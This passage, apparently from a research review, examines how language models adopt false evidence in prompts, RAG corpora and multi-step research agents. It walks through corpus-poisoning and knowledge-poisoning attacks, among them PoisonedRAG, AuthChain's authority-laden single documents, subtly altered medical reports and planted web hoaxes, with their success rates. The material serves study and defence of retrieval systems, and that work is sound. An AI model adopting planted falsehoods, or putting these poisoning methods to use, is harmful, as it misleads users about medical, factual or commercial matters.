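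In the strangest exception, GPT-4o accepted a tenfold change to the Olympic record for men's 10,000-metre speed skating, which raised it to 8 minutes 10 seconds. The dataset's "correct" answer was about 49 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. The best skaters take over 12 minutes. The largest change therefore made the record more plausible, so the example is better evidence of an error in the dataset than of the model's willingness to believe false information.

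Absurd changes can also reveal the correct answer. When asked for one man's birthplace, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv from memory. When given a document that said "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which was correct. It may have recognised the distorted name or found other clues on the page. Either way, it did not reject the document and return to its answer from memory, but counting only adopted falsehoods would not show the difference.

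### What newer models do

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) later ran *ClashEval*'s documents through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-35B, a much newer open model. They scored each model by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. With a plain prompt, Qwen scored 84.6 on the original documents and −71.7 on the altered ones, and Llama scored 75.3 and −55.0. Newer models can still repeat altered documents, but Pham and Tran do not break down the results by the size of the change.

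Pham and Tran's own test gives reason to doubt that distance reliably protects the model. They asked questions about Wikidata facts and replaced the correct answer in the supplied facts with a wrong one. Of the questions Qwen could answer by itself, it got only 8.2% right after reading the wrong fact. Some of the wrong facts were far-fetched. When the supplied facts named Vladimir Lenin as the writer of *The Double Helix*, James Watson's book about DNA, the model answered "Vladimir Lenin". The model may accept a bare list of facts more readily than a web page because the list looks like a database, which could explain part of the difference from *ClashEval*.

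Among newer work, MisBelief's difficulty levels and Sun and colleagues' comparison of plausible and implausible contradictions come closest to testing distance from the model's belief. Both suggest that plausible errors do more harm. Unlike *ClashEval*, neither varied the size of one error step by step, so the evidence that adoption falls gradually as the error grows still comes mainly from models released by mid-2024.

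The finding about confidence has held up better. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked five models 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training cutoffs. They then added a passage with a plausible false answer and told the models that the text might be wrong. These are the adoption rates, divided by whether the model had answered correctly without a passage:

| Model | Had answered correctly | Had not answered correctly |
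|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 94.0% |

All five models adopted fewer false answers on questions they could already answer than on questions they couldn't. This comparison is coarser than *ClashEval*'s, because it sorts questions by a single closed-book reply and the two groups probably differ in subject and difficulty. For recent events that few models knew about, GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers, which is close to what a sensible reader would do with only a plausible report to go on.

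Stronger knowledge also makes models less likely to accept a premise they are supposed to accept. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) found that models were worse at following made-up facts in the languages where they recalled real facts best. When one model was told that Li Wei lives in Russia and asked who lives there, it answered that Li Wei did not, because the name was Chinese.

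### Subtle and explicit conflicts

In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether subtle conflicts do more harm than open ones. They took facts from Wikidata and replaced each answer with another of the same type. A "misinformation" conflict only states the new answer. A "temporal" conflict adds a future date, as in the claim that Elon Musk is the chief executive of Google in 2035. A "semantic" conflict adds a description that makes the subject a different person or thing with the same name. Llama 3 70B wrote supporting evidence for each claim as a Wikipedia entry, a book or a news report. The collection has about 7.5 million pairs of claims and evidence.

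The researchers tested twelve models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions that the models could answer correctly. With only contrary evidence in the prompt, every model had a memorization ratio below 50%. The ratios were lower for temporal and semantic conflicts than for misinformation. For Llama 2 70B, the researchers report 9.5% for misinformation, 7.8% for temporal conflicts and 3.7% for semantic conflicts. They attribute these figures to prompts with evidence on both sides, but the figures fit the one-sided test better, because they also report that all ratios exceeded 50% when the prompt included evidence for the model's answer. Xie and colleagues found the same preference for passages that agree with the model's answer.

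*ConflictBank* concludes that conflicts closely related to a model's knowledge confuse it more than explicit errors do. But all three kinds of conflict it tests (explicit errors, changes over time, and shared names) replace the answer with another of the same type, so the new answer should be about equally far from the model's own in each. The kinds differ in whether the passage and the model's memory can both be true. A person may lead one company today and another in 2035, and two people can share a name. A model that adopts the new answer in these cases may have concluded that the question was about the other date or person. *ConflictBank* is therefore better evidence about the effect of ambiguity than about the effect of small errors.

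### When the misleading text is true

A search for one year's figure often returns a page about another year, and that page may be accurate. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared accurate pages about the wrong date with false ones. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, and the correct answer is $9. A true passage about the wrong date says it was $10 on 1 January 2016, and a false passage says it was $10 on 1 January 2015. Both passages point to the same wrong answer, so the answer distance is the same.

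The benchmark has 959 multiple-choice questions in which a true passage misleads because it concerns the wrong time, place or entity. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered them. When a model had answered a question correctly with no passage, the true passage led it to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases on average, and a false passage did so in 75.4%. True passages misled one model, OLMo 2 13B, almost as often as false ones did. Without that model, the averages are 20.6% and 75.1%.

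Adding the correct passage reduced the effect of the true but inapplicable one to 0.9%, but the false passage still misled the models in 21.0% of cases. That rate was 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. The passages followed the question, so the first passage was also the closest to the question.

This seems to contradict *ConflictBank*, where evidence about a namesake misled models more than a plain falsehood did. The results probably differ because *MisleadQA* names the date, place or entity in both the question and the passage, so a model can detect a mismatch. The mismatch is harder to detect when two things share a name. On questions of that kind, the true passages led models to the wrong answer 73.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for one set of questions about places.

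Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate prompt, whether each true but inapplicable passage applied to the question. The models correctly said no in 62.4% of cases. They chose the misleading answer 66.1% of the time when they wrongly judged that the passage applied, and still chose it 20.3% of the time when they correctly judged that it did not. Because the judgment and the answer came from separate prompts, a model could have noticed the mismatch in one and missed it in the other.

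*TruthTrap* pairs questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, with accurate hints chosen to persuade models of a wrong option. Nine models chose the option the hint favoured up to 77% of the time. They often misjudged the hints when asked about them in isolation, yet still used them in their answers. A model's assessment of a passage is therefore a poor guide to whether the passage will affect its answer.

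### Why near errors might be more persuasive

False claims close to the model's own belief could do more harm than distant ones because they are more plausible, are harder to notice, or share most of their content with facts the model has stored.

Plausibility has the most direct support. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) found that every model it tested gave plausible sentences a higher probability than nearly identical implausible ones. So models rank possible answers before they read any passage. A false answer that already ranks high should be easier to accept, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that it is. This would also explain why GPT-4o accepted a skating record of eight minutes more readily than one of five seconds. However, a suitable surrounding story can make an implausible sentence more probable, and a false passage can supply that story.

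If near errors succeed because models overlook them, then making a model check for conflicts should help. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash state the passage's answer and its own, compare them, and identify the claim on which they disagreed. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| How the passage was altered | Ordinary prompt | Explicit comparison |
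|---|---|---|
| A name was swapped | 58.4% | 88.0% |
| A statement contradicted the facts | 56.0% | 83.2% |
| A date or period was shifted | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence was added | 68.8% | 69.9% |

The large gains on swapped names and contradictions suggest that models often fail to compare a passage with what they know unless told to. The small gains on the other two types are within the margin of error. Shifted dates may be hard to catch even during a deliberate check, which would support the idea that subtle errors are harder to notice. But if that were the explanation, shifted dates should have done more harm than swapped names under the ordinary prompt, and they did less. Gemini also wrote the altered passages, so it may have found some types unusually easy or hard to recognise.

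Measurements from inside the model suggest that noticing a conflict and resolving it are separate problems. Pham and Tran compared a model's next-word probabilities with and without the supplied facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, wrong facts changed these probabilities more than right ones did on 68% of questions, so some sign of the conflict was present. But when the facts were wrong, the average change was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367), so it did not indicate whether to trust the model's answer or the supplied facts. Pham and Tran also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found both competing answers represented inside a model even when it stated only one.

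The idea that shared content causes the harm has weaker support. On this view, a passage about the iPhone 16 and its A17 chip might activate what the model has stored about that phone, making the whole passage seem familiar. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reading a false statement made related true statements more probable, and vice versa. Shared content should therefore help the correct answer as well as the false one. The false statements still cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added text was true or was the model's own earlier answer, so not all of the loss came from the falsehood.

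### Measuring drift inside the model

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, looked for the effect of relevance in models' internal states. They gave six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters questions from TruthfulQA, adding one more snippet of text in each of 15 rounds. One series used relevant text that was mostly accurate with a few subtle errors, and the other used irrelevant text. After each round, they took the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it predicts the next word, and calculated how far it had moved from the state with no added text:

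drift = 1 − cos(*h*ₜ, *h*₀)

Here *h*₀ is the vector with no added text and *h*ₜ is the vector after round *t*. A drift of 0 means the direction has not changed. The paper concludes that models absorb relevant text more deeply, which leads to confident errors that are hard to correct.

Its own figures don't support a general rule. After 15 rounds, relevant text had caused more drift than irrelevant text in three of the models and less in the other three. In Llama 3 8B, drift was 0.212 with relevant text and 0.198 with irrelevant text, but in Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.228 and 0.273. Drift also measures only how much the model's state moved, so it may be as large when the model rejects a passage as when it accepts it.

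Wei and colleagues also describe a point at which the model's attention "locks" and errors become hard to correct. They place it where the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they use to measure change in attention, levels off at about 0.69. All six models reached nearly the same value, which is almost exactly the measure's maximum when calculated with natural logarithms (ln 2, or 0.693). The calculation compares attention over a short prompt with attention over an increasingly long one, so the plateau may reflect prompt length more than any change in what the model accepts.

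The error rates are also hard to interpret, because between 78% and 90% of answers already counted as wrong after a single relevant snippet, which left little room for an increase. Irrelevant text led to even more errors, the opposite of what a closeness effect would produce. In two of the rounds, two models also have results identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. The study offers useful ways to measure internal change but little reliable evidence that closeness causes harm.

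### Why strong belief protects and closeness endangers

A false passage does more harm when it is close to the model's belief, but less when that belief is strong. Both effects follow if the harm depends on the probability the model gave to the false answer before reading the passage. The model's confidence in its belief determines how much probability is left for all the wrong answers together, and closeness determines how much of that goes to a particular one.

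Suppose a passage multiplies the weight of the answer it supports by 50. A moderately confident model starts with 90% on the A18, 9% on the A17 and 0.01% on the Pentium 4, and the rest is spread over other chips. A very confident model starts with 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.0001%. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, the false answer has these probabilities:

| Model's belief in the A18 | After a passage naming the A17 | After a passage naming the Pentium 4 |
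|---|---|---|
| Moderate (90%) | 83% | 0.5% |
| Very strong (99.9%) | 4% | 0.005% |

The near error overrides the moderate belief but not the very strong one, and the far-fetched error overrides neither. This fits both of *ClashEval*'s trends. A tester who varies the distance between the false evidence and the model's belief without recording the model's confidence could therefore find that distance has a large effect on obscure facts and almost none on famous ones.

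Real models don't follow the calculation exactly. A model that gave the passage only moderate weight would not name Lenin as the writer of *The Double Helix*, whatever plausible probability it started from. The model that gave this answer seems to have copied it from the passage without weighing it against its memory. Models can also be misled when they know the right answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that grade answers to questions about images. The models could answer the questions themselves 93.2% of the time, but plausible explanations still led them to accept wrong answers. More persuasive rhetoric did not consistently make this worse.

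### Do larger models resist better?

Studies disagree on whether larger models, which usually know more, resist false evidence better. Longpre and colleagues found that larger T5 models did, but *ConflictBank* found the reverse with Llama 2. With one passage on each side, the average memorization ratio fell by 5.1 points from the 7-billion to the 13-billion version, and by another 6.4 points in the 70-billion version. *MisleadQA* found a similar trend in Qwen3 when the prompt contained only a false passage. Adoption rose from 63.7% in the 8-billion version to 70.9% in the 14-billion and 85.4% in the 32-billion.

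Part of this difference could come from how the tests select questions. The largest Qwen3 model answered 512 questions correctly without a passage and the smallest answered 388, so the larger model's set may include more questions that it can only just answer. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if the larger model's set included all 388 of the smaller one's questions, and it adopted the false answer on all 124 extra questions, it would still have adopted the false answer on about 81% of the shared questions, compared with 64% for the smaller model.

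Other studies found that larger or more capable models resist false information better. In the medical tests by Linzmayer and Elhadad, GPT-5.4 chose the false option much less often than two smaller models. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in false claims so that they remained false. Most large models rejected these claims more than 90% of the time, while Llama 3.2 1B did so only about 5% of the time. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into models' written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In these last two tests, a model can do well by checking a number or a calculation, without choosing between a document and its memory.

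The studies also differ in how well they isolate the effect of model size. *ConflictBank* and *MisleadQA* compare sizes within a family of models, which keeps the training fairly similar. Comparisons between GPT-5.4 and a small open model mix the effect of size with the effects of newer training and, in many cases, more reasoning before the answer. *FutureBench* also mixes size with newer training, since GPT-5.1 is newer than the GPT-4.1 mini it outperformed.

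Which model looks easier to mislead can depend on the outcome measured. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o, the larger model, adopted the false value more often than Llama 3, but it also kept its correct answer more often, because Llama 3 gave so many answers that matched neither source. The evidence suggests that larger models within a family read and follow a plausible false passage more readily. Newer training can outweigh that tendency, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model will resist false evidence.

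## Poisoning attacks that place false passages in the corpus

Most of the experiments described so far put the false passage directly into the prompt, which an attacker can rarely do. In corpus poisoning, the attacker instead adds documents to the corpus, and a planted document can affect an answer only if the search step retrieves it from what may be millions of others.

### How retrieval and adoption combine

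Suppose an attacker plants one false page for each of 1,000 questions. The search returns the planted page for 600 of the questions (60%), and the model adopts the false answer on 300 of those 600 (50%). The attack has then affected 30% of the answers:

share of answers affected = retrieval rate × adoption rate when retrieved = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

A test that put every page into the prompt might have reported 50%. Under the formula, a more persuasive page can also do less damage if it is retrieved less often. With 90% adoption but only 30% retrieval, the attack would affect 27% of answers.

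Multiplying rates from two separate experiments can give the wrong result, because both rates are likely to be higher for obscure subjects, where few genuine pages compete with the planted one and the model's memory is weak. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are obscure, with 90% retrieval and 80% adoption, and the other half are well known, with 30% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the attack now succeeds on 360 obscure questions and 30 well-known ones, which is 39% of the total rather than 30%. A tester therefore has to measure adoption on the questions for which the search returned the planted page.

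### Five planted texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must return the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and a model given only that text must produce the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Later researchers have often used their attack as a baseline.

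They assumed an attacker who could neither read the corpus nor question the model, and who in the main version knew nothing about the search model either. They chose 100 questions from each of three collections and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question. The success rate is the share of target questions for which the answer contained the attacker's chosen answer:

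| Question collection | Genuine texts in the corpus | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Success rate with PaLM 2 | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 89–96% |

Knowing the search model made little difference. With PaLM 2, an attacker with that knowledge succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of the questions.

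On Natural Questions, texts that met only one condition did worse. Texts that matched the question but supported no answer took all five retrieved places, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that supported the false answer but weren't tailored to the search took about half of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the untailored texts took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A page that directly addressed one of those questions but got the answer wrong by honest mistake might have had the same effect.

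Zou and colleagues also tried planting prompt injections instead of false evidence. The injections succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items, compared with 97% for false evidence, partly because the search returned the injections less often.

The size of the corpus gave almost no protection. In a further test with 21,015,324 passages from Wikipedia, five planted texts per question still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so adding millions of passages about other subjects does not push the planted texts out of the results. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the search returned planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked accuracy on a general set of questions would probably not have noticed the attack.

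These success rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. With five planted texts and five retrieved passages, the model usually received no genuine evidence, and earlier experiments found that models were easiest to sway when all the evidence supported one side. When the system retrieved 50 passages, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that at most a tenth of the passages were false.

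The success rate also includes questions that the system got wrong without an attack. It originally answered 70 of the 100 Natural Questions items correctly, so at least 27 of the 97 successes were on questions it already got wrong. Counting any reply that contains the false answer can also inflate the rate, since a reply may mention the answer only to reject it. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, GPT-4's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

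### One planted document

An attacker who can plant only one document has to overcome the genuine passages that the search returns with it. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed AuthChain for this situation in *One Shot Dominance*. Its document combines a chain of evidence that covers every part of the question with signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question.

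Chang and colleagues reported how often the search returned the document separately from how often the attack succeeded, which makes it possible to estimate adoption. These are the results on Natural Questions, averaged over six models:

| Planted document | Search returned it | Answer contained the falsehood | Estimated adoption when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PoisonedRAG text | 97% | 56% | 58% |
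| Chain of evidence only | 93% | 62% | 66% |
| Signs of authority only | 65% | 55% | 85% |
| AuthChain (both) | 94% | 78% | 83% |

The last column is the success rate divided by the retrieval rate. It may be slightly too high because the models might have given some of the false answers even without the document.

The document with only signs of authority was the most persuasive, but the search missed it about a third of the time. So it did no more damage overall than the PoisonedRAG text, which was much less convincing but much easier to find. A test that put both texts directly into the prompt would have made the authoritative one look far more dangerous. AuthChain did more damage than either because it was almost as persuasive as the authoritative text and almost as easy to find as the PoisonedRAG text.

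In another experiment, Chang and colleagues mixed false documents with true ones on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When three quarters of the documents were true, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time if the false document was only a genuine one with the answer changed, and 46.1% of the time if signs of authority were also added. This effect was much larger than that of official labels in the medical experiments described earlier. The recent date may partly explain the difference, because it suggests that the model's memory is out of date. The additions also made the document longer, so the experiment can't show how much the institution or the date contributed.

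When researchers gave GPT-3.5 three rounds of related dialogue before the target question, AuthChain's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 74% to 57%, and the rate for a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 54% to 24%. The researchers suggest that the dialogue contained evidence for the correct answer. If so, tests that ask each question in isolation overstate the risk to users who have already been discussing the subject.

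The original attack also had lower success rates in more recent tests. Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *RIPRAG*, ran PoisonedRAG against four newer models, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on the same three question collections. Averaged over the models and collections, it succeeded 56% of the time with three planted texts and 37% with one. Individual results with one text ranged from 15% to 60%. The drop from more than 90% can't be attributed to better models alone, because the researchers also planted fewer texts and added a reranker. Using a more elaborate pipeline that combined several search methods made almost no further difference (36% with one text).

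Xi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could plant trial documents, question the system and learn from its replies. With one document per question, this attacker succeeded between 35% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the search method. Someone who can edit a public source and query a chatbot built on it has roughly this access, but few outsiders could plant documents in a company's private files.

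### Why planted text outranks genuine text

An attacker can beat millions of genuine passages without seeing any of them, because a planted passage has to outscore only the best genuine one, which may be a poor match for the question. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the 2026 workshop study, give an example in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The question was how many episodes season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has. The closest genuine passage in the corpus was a note about how television ratings had been calculated, which didn't contain the answer and had a similarity score of 1.22. A planted passage that directly gave a wrong number scored 1.41.

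Jinyan Su and colleagues planted five false passages per question and recorded how often at least one ranked first. Across five search models, this happened for 83% to 98% of HotpotQA questions and 47% to 88% of Natural Questions items. When the system kept ten passages, they included at least one planted passage for at least 97% of HotpotQA questions and at least 83% of Natural Questions items.

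They then wrote true passages in the same way and planted those instead. The search models returned these "guiding" passages about as often as the false ones or somewhat more often. The gap was largest for one version of DPR, a search model trained on pairs of questions and passages. It ranked a guiding passage first for 75% of Natural Questions items and a false one first for 54%. The researchers suggest the true passages were more like the model's training data. If so, the advantage may disappear on subjects the training data did not cover.

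The choice of search model also affected the final answers. With ten retrieved passages and the same ordinary prompt, GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 44.9 with the search model Contriever and 60.0 with the better version of DPR. Claude 3.5's scores were 75.9 and 80.9. A team that compared language models without controlling for the search step could easily mistake the effect of retrieval for a difference in the models' resistance to poisoning.

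Guiding passages also restored more accuracy than ordinary search results did. When Jinyan Su and colleagues kept one false passage in the prompt and added more genuine passages from the corpus, accuracy barely improved, even though the share of false evidence fell. Adding guiding passages clearly improved accuracy, especially when the prompt contained several false passages. The likely reason is that many of the genuine passages, like the note about ratings, contained nothing about the answer, and a true passage helps most when it answers the question as directly as the false one does.

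### Subtle errors in medical records

The attacks above target a question chosen in advance. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask. Their attack, M3Att, targets systems that take a medical image, retrieve similar images with their written reports, and use those reports to answer a question. The attacker slightly changes some images so that the search returns them for many queries, and puts false information in the attached reports. The attack poisoned fewer than 1% of the records in the corpus.

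The false reports contain no obvious mistakes. They may make a finding sound less severe, replace a diagnosis with a similar-looking one, or reduce the urgency of a recommendation. Yang and colleagues chose such errors because they expected models with good medical knowledge to correct blatant ones. That expectation fits the finding in *ClashEval* that models followed a document less often as its errors grew. But Yang and colleagues compared the subtle errors with clean reports and another attack, not with blatant versions of the same errors, so their experiments don't show how much the subtlety helped the attack.

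Across five models and several tasks, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78%. That average includes many questions for which the search returned no poisoned record. On true-or-false questions about one collection of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored as follows, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Condition | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 61.3 |
| Clean corpus | 73.2 |
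| Poisoned corpus, all questions | 63.5 |
| Poisoned corpus, only questions for which the search returned a poisoned record | 50.0 |

Across all questions, the attack removed most of the benefit of retrieval. When a poisoned record reached the prompt, GPT-5 did worse than it had with no retrieval, although those questions may also have been harder than the rest. The gap between the clean score and the score for all questions is approximate, because the clean score is an average over different search models and the other score comes from just one of them.

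In these tests, the model received only the top search result. On another collection of chest X-rays, with the same search model, the top result was a poisoned record for 33% of queries, and the top five included at least one poisoned record for 76%. Retrieving more records would therefore give the model poisoned ones more often, but usually alongside clean ones.

People also found the altered reports hard to spot. Two doctoral students in medicine looked for poisoned reports in sets of 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reports they found with the share of reports they flagged that were in fact poisoned, was 0.49 out of 1 when 20 reports were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. The second score overstates how badly they did, because a few false alarms lower the score sharply when there are only two poisoned reports to find.

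An attacker who only wants to break a system may need to plant even less. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2026) reports that a single planted item cut accuracy to 0% in systems that retrieve images and text. A failure that complete would be much easier to notice than a slightly softened diagnosis.

### Planted pages in live AI search

On the open web, an attacker needs a search engine to find the false page, index it and rank it above other pages, steps that most laboratory studies skip. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the approach failed for most of the researchers' other topics. An invented concept is an easy case because there are no genuine pages about it and the model learned nothing about it in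 training.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. He had a similar advantage, because few web pages would have discussed his hot-dog eating. Neither case shows that a planted page can displace a well-documented fact.

Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* reported in June 2026 that Reddit users had made up a story that US Vice President JD Vance had bitten President Donald Trump and given him rabies. They spread it through false posts, screenshots and a fake website, and AI search tools repeated it. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), DuckDuckGo's AI search summary at one point included the false claim that Trump had died of rabies. AdNews links the hoax to r/poison, a Reddit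 group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false data to AI systems. The intent to mislead these systems is therefore clear, and the false claim did reach users, but these reports are not evidence that it harmed anyone. Despite AdNews' headline, the false summary isn't evidence of damage to the underlying model either, because the model may have repeated what the search returned.

Fake shops are a more serious danger because they can cost people money. Landymore describes tests by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, including imitations of real retailers and sellers of knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If the 57% applied equally to each chatbot, Perplexity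 would have recommended a risky shop in about 9% of its answers (0.15 × 0.57). Podqi did not count how many shoppers lost money.

TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), based on findings by the scam-checking service Ask Silver, carries a headline about scammers getting their sites into ChatGPT's results. But a fake shop's appearance in an answer doesn't show that its owners set out to manipulate chatbots. They may well intend to cheat customers, but they may have built the site for ordinary search engines and reached ChatGPT as a side effect.

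Intent is even harder to establish in a case Elliott (2026) describes in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*. Elliott, a reporter at ProPublica, was finishing a story when Google's AI answers made him think he had missed something major. Their source was the fictional website of a real registered company. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil-storage business also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrician's office. The false information nearly misled him, whether or not anyone wrote it with an AI system in mind.

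## False evidence in agents that search in many steps

A research agent runs a language model in a loop to investigate a question and write a report. It splits the question into parts, searches for each part, reads some of the results, takes notes and decides whether to search again, whereas an ordinary RAG system searches only once. OpenAI and Google both offer such agents under the name Deep Research. Repeated searching gives the agent more chances to find a correction, but also to retrieve a false page.

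An agent's notes can also make a guess look like a fact. Suppose an agent comparing phones finds a forum post in which a stranger guesses that the iPhone 16 has an A17 chip. If the agent's notes say only "iPhone 16: A17", the model that later uses them to write the report can't tell that the claim was a guess. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a tentative finding can become a firm one in this way when an agent condenses its stored notes.

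### How notes lose the source of a claim

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured this loss with 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. In each set, several pages repeated a claim that went back to one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. When asked directly about the claim's origin, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgment of the claim's origin to the summary reduced that number to 3.

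Some models avoid the mistake when they can read all the pages themselves. GPT-4o-mini presented 96% of the weak claims as established, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none of them that way. Those two models also accepted more than 90% of similar claims backed by independent records, so they weren't rejecting everything. But Jiao and colleagues note that developers often use cheaper models for searching. A strong model that writes the final report may then receive only a weaker model's notes.

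### False documents in 100 research tasks

*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, published in July 2026, tested whether false documents change an agent's final report. The paper introduced MisKnow-Agent, which writes false documents for a given research task, and applied it to 100 tasks from the DeepResearch Bench collection. One task asks how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst when they don't know which way the catalyst is facing. The false documents for this task said that the chemistry program Gaussian had a new setting that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

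DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in total, in four styles. It attributed them to 15 invented institutions per task, five each of high, medium and low authority. Five models with web access checked each document, and the software revised any that a model judged to be real. After these checks and manual screening, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers also checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative sources and confirmed that they were false.

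The researchers then added documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. Each agent ran with three models, making six combinations. A report counted as an adoption only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned the claim, called it uncertain or rejected it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro classified the reports, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

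With no false documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusions. With one false document, an average of 54.7% did. The rate was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. The false conclusions were so specific that an agent was very unlikely to reach one by chance, so the 0% rate shows that the documents caused the adoptions. Reports that did not adopt a false conclusion may still have been inaccurate.

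Extra documents after the first had little further effect, whereas repeated claims made several models more likely to change single answers. The extra documents probably added little because one document already contained invented studies and statistics, and the others for the same task repeated its conclusion and figures.

The researchers also separated retrieval from adoption. These are the results with up to three high-authority documents in the style of academic papers:

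| Model | Agent | Retrieved a false document | Adopted the conclusion when retrieved | Adopted it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

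With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker looks much safer than DeerFlow, but mainly because it retrieved the false documents less often. Intern-S1-Pro was also the only model with a statistically significant difference between the agents.

DeerFlow's searches stay close to the original question, and it passes the documents it finds to the step that writes the report. WebThinker makes narrower searches and condenses what it finds, which the researchers suggest may remove some false evidence before the agent writes its report. But condensing can also do harm if it leaves out the wrong details, as in *LaunderBench*, where a summary kept the claim but dropped the warning about its source.

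### Authority, style and Gemini's results

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its web search on. These are the adoption rates:

| False documents | Average of the six open combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
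| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social or forum post | 37.5% | 28% |
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents | 61.0% | 54% |

The authority comparison is fairly well controlled, because the instructions to the document writer kept the quality of the writing the same and changed only the apparent publisher and its web address. The style comparison is harder to interpret because the styles also differed in length. The papers were 1,200 to 2,000 words long, the blogs 700 to 1,100, the news articles 450 to 800 and the posts 120 to 300. The longer the type of document, the more harmful it was, so the extra length and detail may explain much of the apparent effect of academic style.

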